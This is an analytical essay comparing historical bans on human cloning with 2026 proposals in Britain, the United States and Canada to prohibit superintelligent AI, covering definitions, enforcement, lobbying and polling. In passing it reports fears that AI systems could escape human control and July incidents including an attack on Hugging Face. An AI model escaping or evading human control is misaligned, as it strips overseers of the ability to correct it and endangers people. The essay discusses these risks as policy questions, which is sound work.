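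Parliament replaced the Act with a stricter rule that took effect on 1 October 2009. Doctors can now place only a "permitted embryo" in a woman, which is one made from a permitted egg and permitted sperm and whose DNA nobody has altered. Because the law lists what is allowed and forbids everything else, Parliament doesn't have to predict the next technique. Ministers can make exceptions to prevent serious mitochondrial disease, which passes from mother to child, and they did so in 2015.

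The American superintelligence bill would treat advanced AI similarly after its pause, requiring developers to get approval for each model. But an official would have to judge a model by what it might be able to do, whereas a doctor can tell a permitted embryo from a forbidden one by how it was made.

### Two American bans that blocked each other

In 2001, every member of the US House of Representatives who spoke on the subject opposed cloning to produce a child, according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *House Votes to Ban Human Cloning*. Members voted for two kinds of ban, but neither passed the Senate, and the United States still has no federal law against such cloning.

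| Date | Proposal | What it would have banned | House vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2001 | Jim Greenwood's amendment | Reproductive cloning only | Rejected, 178–249 |
| 31 July 2001 | Dave Weldon's bill | Reproductive and research cloning | Passed, 265–162 |
| 27 February 2003 | Weldon's second bill | Reproductive and research cloning | Passed, 241–155 |
| 6 June 2007 | Diana DeGette's bill | Reproductive cloning only | Failed, 204–213, with two-thirds needed |

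(The figures for Greenwood's amendment come from the roll call in Voteview's *107th Congress > House > Vote 300* (2001). California Healthline's *House OKs Human Cloning Ban, Rejects Research Amendment* gives the margin as 251–176.)

Weldon, a Florida Republican and a doctor, proposed up to ten years in prison for anyone who cloned a human embryo for any purpose, BioWorld (2001) reported. Britain had the same maximum sentence, but for a much narrower offence. Weldon's proposal would also have banned imports of products made from cloned embryos, which might have denied American patients treatments developed that way abroad. President George W. Bush's administration supported a ban on cloning by nuclear transfer.

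The parties supported different bans. In 2003 Republicans backed Weldon's bill by 198 to 16 and Democrats opposed it by 139 to 42, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 39*. Democrats backed DeGette's narrower bill by 190 to 31 and Republicans opposed it by 182 to 14, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 439*. Nearly all these members said they opposed cloned babies, but most voted against at least one bill that would have banned them.

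Bernie Sanders, the sponsor of the superintelligence ban, also voted for the 2003 cloning ban, when he was the only independent in the House. He has therefore supported a pre-emptive ban on a technology before, including its research uses.

The Senate put Weldon's first bill on its calendar on 3 August 2001 and took no further action, according to the US Congress' *Bill Summary & Status for the 107th Congress* (2001). A narrower Senate bill would have banned reproductive cloning but allowed research with some restrictions. Many Democrats supported it, but it never came to a vote, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*.

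Supporters of the broad ban argued that once laboratories held stocks of cloned embryos, a doctor could place one in a woman in a few minutes in private, and the authorities could hardly order her to end the pregnancy. They also objected to the narrow ban on moral grounds. *The Threat of Human Cloning* (2015), published by The New Atlantis, a journal that opposes all human cloning, calls narrow bans "clone-and-kill" laws because they allow scientists to create embryos that they must then freeze indefinitely or destroy.

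### What the states did

The United States has no federal ban on reproductive cloning, but about 15 states have banned it. California acted first, in 1997, with a five-year ban that it later made permanent. Its voters amended the state constitution in 2004 to protect research cloning, according to The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning*. Michigan, Arkansas, North Dakota and South Dakota banned both reproductive and research cloning.

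California's law prohibits cloning for the purpose of starting a pregnancy, so a prosecutor could act before anyone placed an embryo in a womb but would have to prove what the scientist intended. The British cloning Act required proof only of what the doctor had done. Like California's law, Alex Sobel's bill relies partly on intention, since it covers activities "designed to" develop superintelligence.

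Legislators elsewhere passed broad bans more easily. Canada's 2004 law prohibits both reproductive and research cloning, with penalties of up to ten years in prison. Australia banned both in 2002, then allowed research cloning under licence four years later while keeping the ban on reproductive cloning. Australian states copied the national offences into their own law, as New South Wales did in its *Human Cloning for Reproduction and Other Prohibited Practices Act 2003*.

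### The same argument at the United Nations

In August 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to begin work on a treaty against reproductive cloning. No country defended the practice. But the United States, Costa Rica and several mainly Catholic countries wanted the treaty to ban research cloning too, while Britain, Belgium and others refused to give up the research. In November 2003 a committee of the Assembly voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question.

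A year later governments gave up on a treaty and settled for a declaration. The General Assembly adopted it on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It asks countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". A government that thinks research cloning is compatible with both can ignore that part, and the declaration is not binding in any case. Britain and China voted against it, as did France, which had helped start the process. (So did Canada, whose own law already banned both kinds.)

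The United Nations University tried to revive the idea of a binding global ban on reproductive cloning in November 2007. Its report favoured a ban that let each country permit strictly controlled research, because this option had the best political prospects, according to Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences*. Governments did not adopt the proposal.

The count of more than 50 national bans dates from the same article. A search found no newer survey, and the total may well be higher now. It could also vary with the counting method, since some countries rely on medical regulations rather than a criminal law.

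### The 14-day limit

The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired the committee whose work led to the 1990 Act. The committee sat from 1982 to 1984 and recommended that nobody keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. At about that point the first trace of a body axis appears and the embryo can no longer split into twins. The committee could have chosen a slightly different day, but any inspector can check a limit set in days.

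Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, raised the limit in the Lords on 8 January 2026. She said that scientists could keep embryos alive for only a couple of days when the committee proposed it, and that the rule had lasted 40 years. Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) records that she asked for a similar inquiry into advanced AI, with ethicists, philosophers and social scientists. She did not ask for a ban, and she said she welcomed the technology.

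Both supporters and opponents of a moratorium then cited Warnock's example. Hunt told the Lords on 29 January that Warnock had thought through the moral question before the technology was available, and that the resulting rules had given Britain a competitive advantage in embryo research. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable and supported Harding's commission instead, according to Westminster Brief. Lord Clement-Jones recalled that a Lords committee on AI had recommended the same approach eight years earlier, according to Hansard.

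The Warnock limit is good evidence that a country can set a limit on research long before scientists can reach it, and then keep to it. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York kept human embryos alive for about 13 days and then stopped the experiments because of the limit, although American federal law did not require the New York team to stop. But the rule had hardly restricted researchers for the previous 30 years, since no embryo had survived that long in the laboratory. A limit on AI strict enough to prevent superintelligence would probably restrict developers much sooner.

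Warnock's method was also slow, taking eight years from the start of the inquiry to the Act. If Lord Fairfax is right that there may be only five years left to act on superintelligence, the same process would finish too late.

### Is there an equivalent forbidden act?

Placing a cloned embryo in a woman is a single act that a doctor performs at a specific place and time. Building superintelligence would take thousands of people and many training runs, and the developers might not know which run had produced it until afterwards. Sobel's bill therefore needs precursor offences, which require lawmakers to decide which advances bring superintelligence closer. The drafters of the cloning Act didn't have to make that judgement about better microscopes or hormone treatments.

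Even cloning laws have been hard to keep up to date. Britain's 1990 ban did not cover the cloning method that succeeded seven years later. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning* discusses newer techniques that could escape laws written around nuclear transfer, and reports a proposal to ban placing any near-copy of an existing person in a human or animal womb. There is no similarly simple test for superintelligence. Like the 2001 Act, Sobel's bill avoids naming any technique, but it instead describes a capability that experts would dispute in court.

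### Can the useful research continue?

Cloning researchers could accept the British ban on reproductive cloning because their work never required starting a pregnancy. In 2004, less than three years after the ban, the regulator licensed a team in Newcastle to clone embryos for research. Legislators could ban reproductive cloning and still allow research because only reproductive cloning requires placing the embryo in a womb, which is a visible step.

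ControlAI hopes for a similar separation between superintelligence and specialised AI. This is plausible for a system that only predicts protein shapes, but much less so for general-purpose models, whose useful and dangerous skills overlap. Campaigners also fear that a superintelligence could escape before anyone released it, so releasing a model may not be equivalent to transferring a cloned embryo into a womb.

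The Sanders bill has a political problem similar to Weldon's because it combines a ban on something few people openly defend with a pause on models that millions of people use. The history of cloning legislation suggests that a superintelligence ban without the pause would win more votes. Sanders could reply, as Weldon's supporters did, that a narrow ban can't be enforced once everything short of the final step is legal. That argument is stronger for AI because the final step is harder to detect.

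### Who would have to give something up?

Human reproductive cloning had few likely customers, mainly some infertile couples and grieving parents. The biotechnology industry was happy to see it banned as long as the industry could continue its research. By contrast, some of the world's most valuable companies are trying to build superintelligence. Commercial interests like those that helped defeat the broad cloning ban in the Senate would mostly oppose a superintelligence ban from the start.

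Cloning also had negligible military value, because a cloned soldier would begin as a baby and take 18 years to become an ordinary adult. Britain could therefore ban cloning alone without worrying that North Korea might continue, but peers raised that fear about superintelligence. Countries that expect AI to help them win wars would need much more assurance that their rivals had stopped.

### Revulsion and safety

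In a May 2001 Gallup poll, 88% of Americans said cloning humans was morally wrong. Most respondents in the Future of Life Institute's poll opposed superintelligence only until scientists agree it is safe, a condition developers might one day claim to have met.

Some people objected to cloning on similar safety grounds. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action* expects many or most cloned children to have medical problems caused by the procedure, but accepts that this objection would weaken if the technique improved. In *Why Human Reproductive Cloning Should Not in All Cases Be Prohibited* (2000), the legal scholar Robertson argued that society should permit some cloning once research gave reasonable assurance of healthy children. But most legislators also thought that copying a person was wrong in itself, an objection that safer techniques would not answer,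 and the Council of Europe based its protocol on human dignity.

Some campaigners also object to superintelligence on moral grounds, for example because they think nobody should hold so much power. But their case depends mainly on danger, so support for a ban would fall if people came to believe the danger had passed, and could rise quickly after a serious accident.

### Detecting a violation and surviving one

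Work on superintelligence might be easier to detect than cloning while it is under way. A clinic could start a cloned pregnancy with ordinary fertility equipment, and the pregnancy would look like any other. Training a leading AI model takes large data centres that inspectors can find, though they would still have to work out what a company was training. Once the work is finished, cloning is easier to detect, because a DNA test could show that a child was a clone, while a finished AI model is a file that someone could copy and hide.

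The consequences of one violation differ far more. If a doctor cloned a baby, the child and the woman who carried it might suffer badly, but the police could arrest the doctor, which might deter others. A cloning ban that was broken once in 30 years would still be a success. If campaigners are right about superintelligence, one violation could kill everybody, and a law that works by punishing people afterwards would be useless.

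This makes cloning a poor model for enforcing a superintelligence ban, but it does not weaken the case for having one. A country that outlawed cloning to protect a few children has, if anything, more reason to outlaw something that might kill millions, provided it accepts that the risk is real.

### How campaigners and sceptics use cloning

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited human cloning as one of several technologies that society had paused. The example is a fair answer to anyone who thinks technology can never be stopped, but the letter did not discuss how much easier cloning was to give up than AI would be.

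Cloning has featured much less in the British debate than might be expected. When Hunt asked for a moratorium, he did not mention the cloning ban he had taken through the Lords. He could have cited it against the common objection that a ban needs a treaty first, because Britain passed it without one. A search found no sceptic who discussed the cloning bans in connection with superintelligence. Sceptics in the Lords talked instead about nuclear weapons, a less encouraging precedent for a ban.

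### What the laws can take credit for

No one has produced credible evidence of a cloned child. Clonaid, a company founded by a religious sect, announced one in December 2002 but never allowed a test, and Antinori never substantiated his claims either. Nobody appears to have been convicted under the British Act of 2001.

The bans don't fully explain the absence of cloned babies, because none have appeared in places without bans either. The forum post *Why no reproductive human cloning?* notes that it seems to be legal in many parts of the United States and raises the question of why nobody has done it for the money and publicity. American regulators have claimed since 1998 that any attempt would need their permission, which may have deterred some doctors. A better explanation is that cloning works badly. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. In 2018, Chinese scientists reported the first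 monkeys cloned by the same basic method. They had placed 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two surviving infants. A doctor who tried this with people would need many women willing to risk miscarriages and sick children, and would probably lose their licence even where cloning was not a crime.

The laws probably deterred respectable scientists and clinics, and they gave Antinori fewer countries to work in. They may also have discouraged the investment that would have made cloning safer. It is impossible to say how much each effect mattered, because no country encouraged human cloning, which leaves none to compare against.

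Gene editing is a better test of such bans than cloning, because it was much easier to do. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Many countries prohibited this, and Chinese guidelines had forbidden it since 2003. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, but only after the children had been born. His technique worked well enough, and he expected it to make him famous. Developers close to superintelligence would also have a workable technique and the prospect of fame, and they would have a great deal of money at stake.

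## Why governments that accept limited bans stop short of this one

Only the cloning laws in this table have taken effect. They are also the only measures here that governments backed.

| Measure | What it forbids or requests | How it defines the target | Sponsor | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK statement | Requests binding regulation, forbids nothing | No definition | ControlAI | More than 125 signatories, no regulation |
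| UK bill | Superintelligence and automated AI research | AI able to defeat the government and its security forces | Alex Sobel, using ControlAI's draft | Introduced, opposed by the government |
| US bill | Superintelligence permanently, other advanced AI temporarily | AI that exceeds people in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | In committee, lapses in January 2027 |
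| Canadian statement | Requests an international prohibition | AI that can escape oversight and compromise national security | ControlAI | More than 30 MPs and senators, no bill |
| Cloning laws | Starting a cloned pregnancy and, in some countries, cloning embryos at all | Usually by how someone made the embryo | Mostly governments | In force in more than 50 countries by 2007, no US federal law |

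The five cases differ too much to prove why governments refuse to ban superintelligence, but they can show that some explanations fit the evidence badly.

### Hopes for growth and investment

Governments that expect AI to make their countries richer will probably accept bans that cost their industries little and resist expensive ones. The EU's list of forbidden AI uses fits this pattern, as does Britain's cloning law, which let biotechnology companies continue their research.

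Canada is another example. Mark Carney's 2026 budget includes $2.6 billion for AI programmes and highlights a $1.6 billion stake in Cohere (LeBrun, 2026, *Federal Budget Announces Billions to Boost AI and Build Data Centres*). His government expects its investment in AI infrastructure to be a major driver of growth for the rest of the decade. A ban as broad as Sobel's draft could stop Cohere from improving its models, so ministers who backed one would put public money at risk.

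On economic grounds alone, Britain should be much more willing than the United States to support a ban on superintelligence, yet both governments oppose one. Keir Starmer said as prime minister that "Britain will be one of the great AI superpowers". But Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute thinks Britain has little chance of competing with the United States and China in developing AI and should aim to lead in using it, according to Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK’s ‘superpower’ ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*. A country that mainly uses AI would lose little from a narrow ban on building superintelligence. Breese reported that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told an audience that Britain lacked the infrastructure to build superintelligence. Ministers may worry that any ban would put off investors, though they didn't cite this when they rejected Sobel's bill.

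Campaigners reply that specialised AI can provide the growth without the danger. That is true of some medical and scientific tools, but investors are mostly paying for general-purpose models. A better reply is that the gains are uncertain. Hadrian Mertins-Kirkwood, a researcher at the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, told LeBrun there was little evidence that Canada's investments would deliver the promised productivity.

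### Fear that rivals would continue

When the Cabinet Office rejected an emergency kill switch in September, it argued that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere", according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026). The same objection applies to any ban that Britain adopts alone, although the statement was not about Sobel's bill. Donald Trump resists slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage, according to Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

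Rivals do not seem to be the only obstacle. If they were, governments would refuse to stop alone but support an agreement that stopped everyone. The Canadian statement asks only for an international prohibition with verification, yet Carney's government has not endorsed it. Andy Burnham is seeking an international agreement, but without a ban. Both leaders may have settled for something more modest because they think a worldwide ban is unattainable, but they could still have stated it as a long-term aim, as many governments do with nuclear disarmament.

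Past arms control suggests that rivalry between countries does affect whether they accept a ban. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth found that countries are more likely to agree on limits when a weapon has little military value, when it is clear what is forbidden and when they can check that others comply. Human cloning had almost no military value, so Britain could ban it without waiting for other countries. Superintelligence might have more military value than any weapon ever built, if its owner could control it.

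Lord Browne, the former defence secretary, disputes that last condition in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition. He says Britain should first ban development domestically and then build a coalition.

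His argument persuades only governments that share his view of the danger. A leader who expects to control superintelligence has a strong reason to build it first, and one who suspects a rival thinks this way has a reason to hurry. Better evidence that control will fail might therefore build more support for a treaty than another appeal to common interests.

### Difficulty of defining superintelligence

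Courts would find superintelligence much harder to recognise than the single physical act that Britain's 2001 cloning law prohibits. Sanders and Casar seem to have changed their definition of it within a month of announcing their bill. If definition is the main obstacle, we would expect governments to accept or reject a ban according to how clearly it is defined.

Governments don't consistently require a clear definition before they ban something. The EU's ban on manipulation relies on vague terms such as "significant harm", which regulators and courts will have to interpret case by case. In the United States, the bills to ban cloning babies were clear enough, but Congress passed none of them because members disagreed about embryo research. A clear definition helps, but it matters less than whether legislators want the ban.

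In January 2026 Baroness Lloyd told peers that people were still debating the definition of superintelligence. But when ministers rejected the bill in September, they called it the wrong approach. If they had agreed with its aim but disliked the definition, they could have offered to help redraft it, as ministers sometimes do with backbench bills.

ControlAI responds to the difficulty of defining superintelligence by proposing to regulate its precursors, which experts can test. The American sponsors use an exact computing threshold for their pause. Both methods make the law easier to apply but also restrict AI that is nowhere near superintelligence. The difficulty of definition is therefore a good reason to object to these drafts, but a weaker one to reject prohibition altogether.

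### Doubt that it is near or possible

Ministers who think superintelligence is distant have little reason to spend parliamentary time on it. This probably explains some of the vague answers peers received in January. In Canada, Evan Solomon gave a similar reason when he told MPs that leading researchers disagreed about the danger.

But doubt that superintelligence is possible should also make a ban easier to accept, as doubt about environmental weapons did for the 1977 convention on environmental warfare. A minister who was certain that nobody could build superintelligence would expect a narrow ban to do no economic harm. Governments' refusal makes more sense if they think something close to superintelligence is possible and want its benefits.

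Britain also became more concerned during 2026 but kept its position on a ban. Burnham's warning in November came with a cabinet committee and plans for the G20, so the greater concern did affect policy, though he chose a different policy from Sobel's.

Legislators who banned human cloning had much better evidence that it might soon be possible than legislators now have for superintelligence. Dolly the sheep had shown that the method worked in a mammal. No comparable demonstration exists for superintelligence, since the July incidents involved models well short of it.

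Browne answers the doubters by pointing to the first nuclear test, in 1945. Some Manhattan Project scientists worried that the test might ignite the atmosphere, and they went ahead only after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. AI scientists have no comparable calculation, and many think the danger is real. Browne argues that developers should have to show that superintelligence is safe before anyone builds it.

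It is a fair argument about who should carry the burden of proof. But the physicists had equations for the reaction they feared. Nobody has equations for superintelligence because too little is known about it, and their absence doesn't show that the risk is high.

### Industry lobbying

AI companies have far more access to British ministers than their critics do. Of the 530 industry meetings that lgonza counted, the technology department held 314, about five a week. Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while everyone from outside the industry had 28 in total. Twelve AI organisations also hired lobbying firms, with Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each using three.

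These figures come from official disclosures, but they measure access rather than influence. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, as lgonza acknowledges, and a technology minister would meet technology companies under any policy. Many of the meetings may have been about data centres or skills.

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all supported slowing the pace of development in September, as The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) notes, but Trump still refused to slow down. This suggests that companies don't decide policy, though other companies may have given him different advice. None of the three was asking for a ban, so lobbying could still help explain why governments reject one.

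Lobbying by AI companies may not explain why governments stop short of prohibiting superintelligence. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 policy issues in Washington and found that the side with more money won only slightly more often, and that defending the existing policy was a bigger advantage. AI companies have that advantage because developing superintelligence is already legal, and they might keep it even if they lobbied much less.

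Browne accuses company heads of confusing the issue to avoid regulation. ControlAI has responded by lobbying legislators itself. In the United States, it briefed 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 congressional offices, in about nine months with the equivalent of little more than one full-time employee, according to lgonza. This access has not brought ControlAI much influence in Congress so far, since Sanders and Casar launched their bill without naming any other supporters there.

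### Control of parliamentary time

A government that controls the timetable can stop a bill without arguing against it. According to Mondaq, Sobel's bill was unlikely to get much further because it had no government backing and ministers had other priorities. Zero Hour's climate and nature bill, which had a similar problem, has attracted the support of 246 MPs and peers since 2020 but has not become law. When ministers want a law, it can pass very quickly. The cloning ban became law 19 days after the court ruling that made it necessary.

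This explanation only partly fits Sanders and Casar's bill in the United States. The president does not set the timetable in Congress, so a popular bill should be able to advance without him. Yet their bill has gone no further than Sobel's and has fewer visible supporters. Republican leaders controlled the agenda in 2026, which made progress difficult, but other Democrats could still have added their names.

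The government's control of the parliamentary timetable also can't explain why it refuses to support a ban. Ministers sometimes change position when enough of their own MPs rebel. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs voted for a referendum on Europe against their party's instructions, and David Cameron promised one 15 months later. ControlAI's May list included only 25 Labour MPs, and they had signed a request for regulation rather than a ban.

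Campaigners mainly use backbench bills to put pressure on ministers. Backbenchers also have some debating time, and by May 2026 the committee that allocates it had approved a further debate on the risks of advanced AI, according to lgonza. Such debates can't change the law.

### What voters say about a ban

Ministers can't easily blame public opinion for stopping short of a ban. *Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI* (Perrigo, 2025) reported that the British public wanted far stricter rules than its government did, based on a YouGov survey in ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025). The table compares that survey with the Future of Life Institute's American poll and with three polls from September 2026. Those three are covered in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* and several reports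 of a survey for Politico.

| Country and date | Pollster or sponsor | Sample | Question, in summary | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 16–17 January 2025 | YouGov for ControlAI | 2,344 adults | Prohibit AI that is smarter than humans? | 60% in favour |
| US, autumn 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults | Should nobody develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable? | 64% agreed |
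| US, early September 2026 | Data for Progress | More than 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence? | 68% in favour, 25% against |
| UK, US and Canada, 13–15 September 2026 | Public First for Politico | More than 2,000 adults in each | Pause development to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits? | For a pause: 51% in the UK, 48% in the US, 45–51% in Canada |
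| UK, September 2026 | Opinium, shared with LBC | Not reported | What should happen to the most powerful AI? | 37% pause until safeguards are stronger, 18% stop altogether |

The wording of the question makes a large difference. In the two American polls from September 2026, taken within about a week of each other, 68% supported a pause and a ban together, and 48% supported a pause alone. The first poll, by Data for Progress, described the bill's aims and asked whether people supported it. The second, by Public First, offered the benefits of further development as an alternative, and 22% of its American respondents didn't know, according to The Blaze. Some of the gap may also reflect the difference between likely voters and all adults. New warnings probably don't explain it, since Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic came between the two polls and should have raised the second figure.

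Answers also depend on which danger the question mentions. In ControlAI's survey, support for a prohibition was 60% for AI smarter than humans, 63% for AI that could improve itself, and 75% for AI that could break out of its environment. Sobel's definition, which is about defeating the authorities, might therefore be more popular than one about intelligence.

People are much less keen on stopping AI research in general. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Baron and colleagues, 2024) found that only 21% of British adults thought creating superintelligence was a good idea, yet a ban on new AI research was the only policy in the survey that more people opposed than supported. Similarly, Opinium found 18% support for stopping development altogether. A government could reasonably conclude that voters want limits on superintelligence but would dislike a law that also stopped ordinary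 models from improving.

A search found no Canadian poll on banning superintelligence. An Angus Reid survey published just before Carney's AI strategy found that 68% of Canadians wanted heavy regulation even if it slowed development, but 74% doubted that any government could regulate quickly enough to keep up, according to Western Standard's *POLL*. In an August 2025 Leger poll of 1,518 people, 85% supported government regulation, CTV News reported. That question mentioned ethical and safe use but no drawbacks, which probably made it easier to agree with.

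Support for a ban may also be shallow. A British petition for a global ban, Woolley's *Seek a global ban on superintelligence*, had 63 signatures in June 2026, far short of the 10,000 needed for a government response. Few people may have heard of the petition, so the number is poor evidence of what voters think, but it suggests that most supporters were not looking for ways to act. MPs are more likely to respond to voters who write to them than to those who only express support when a pollster asks.

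Polls also give some support to the alternative Burnham chose. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC in October 2026 that it was extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Just under half said the same about competing with China. Trump's voters are more worried about losing the race, and nearly half thought the United States should not fall behind in AI even if staying ahead meant taking risks, InfoCom reported. By contrast, most people in several of the six countries in the Politico survey would accept falling behind for safety, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

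### Did the July incidents lead to the bills?

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked the British and American bills to growing fears that AI systems would escape human control. The order of events makes this plausible. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, both bills followed in September, and Burnham gave his warning in November.

However, the demand for a ban existed before the incidents. The Future of Life Institute's Statement, the Lords debate on a moratorium and the Canadian campaign all came first, and Browne's commentary was online by mid-June. ControlAI had also drafted a British bill by May, when it mentioned on its campaign page taking one to Downing Street, but it did not publish the text that Sobel used until September. Even earlier, in October 2023, 60% of British respondents wanted policy to prevent superintelligent AI, according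 to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023).

The incidents may still have affected when politicians acted, and Sanders's office used them to argue for his bill. But Parliament and Congress both take a long break in August, so early September was a natural time to introduce new proposals. The American midterms were also two months away, and Burnham had only just become prime minister. Any of these could have led politicians to act when they did, even without an attack on Hugging Face.

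Coxon's resignation is easier to rule out as a cause of the bills, because he left Anthropic on 8 September, the day Sobel introduced his bill and five days after Sanders announced his own. It may have encouraged MPs and peers to sign the letter of 11 September, and it put ministers under more pressure to respond.

Canada offers a rough comparison. Its politicians saw the same news from July onwards, but no Canadian bill followed within five months, even though public concern rose. The share of Canadians who named AI as one of the greatest threats went from 10% in April to 26% in November, according to the Abacus Data polls that LeBrun cites. That period includes the incidents, Coxon's resignation and several later attacks, so the polls can't show which of them contributed to the rise.

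Burnham's warning is less closely connected to the July events, because the evidence he gave MPs was the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and the AI Security Institute's letter. The July events probably made him and others more willing to listen, but he might have reached the same position without them. Accounts from Sobel, Sanders and Burnham of when they decided to act would be better evidence than the dates.

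### Why refusing a ban could be sound policy

A government can take the danger seriously and still have good reasons to reject these bills. Sobel's draft would put ordinary AI research at legal risk, and the American pause would stop nearly every new flagship model. Those harms would be immediate and fairly certain, while the benefit depends on whether superintelligence is possible, whether people would fail to control it, and whether the law would prevent it from being built.

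This argument is strongest for Britain. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Even if he is right, a British ban would directly remove almost none of that risk if nobody can build superintelligence in Britain, as Narayan claims. The ban would then be worth having only if it persuaded other countries to follow. Ministers could reasonably think that Britain would have more influence by testing models and advising other governments. A ban might even weaken that influence, because the AI Security Institute depends on companies choosing to share their models.

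Waiting could also lead to a better law. Researchers may learn which abilities are dangerous, and a threshold set today could soon be out of date, as the American one nearly is. Ministers have not ruled out narrower measures, and Parliament could act quickly if the evidence changed, as it did over cloning.

Campaigners answer that waiting is sensible when a government can correct its mistake later, but that it could not do so if superintelligence escaped control. Warning of the danger might also come too late for Parliament to respond. The objections to a British ban are much weaker against a conditional international prohibition, which would also restrict foreign developers and could end once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe.

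The case for refusing these bills is therefore stronger than the case for refusing to seek any prohibition. Ministers could argue their position more convincingly if they named the test results or incidents that would lead them to support a prohibition. None of the three governments appears to have done so.
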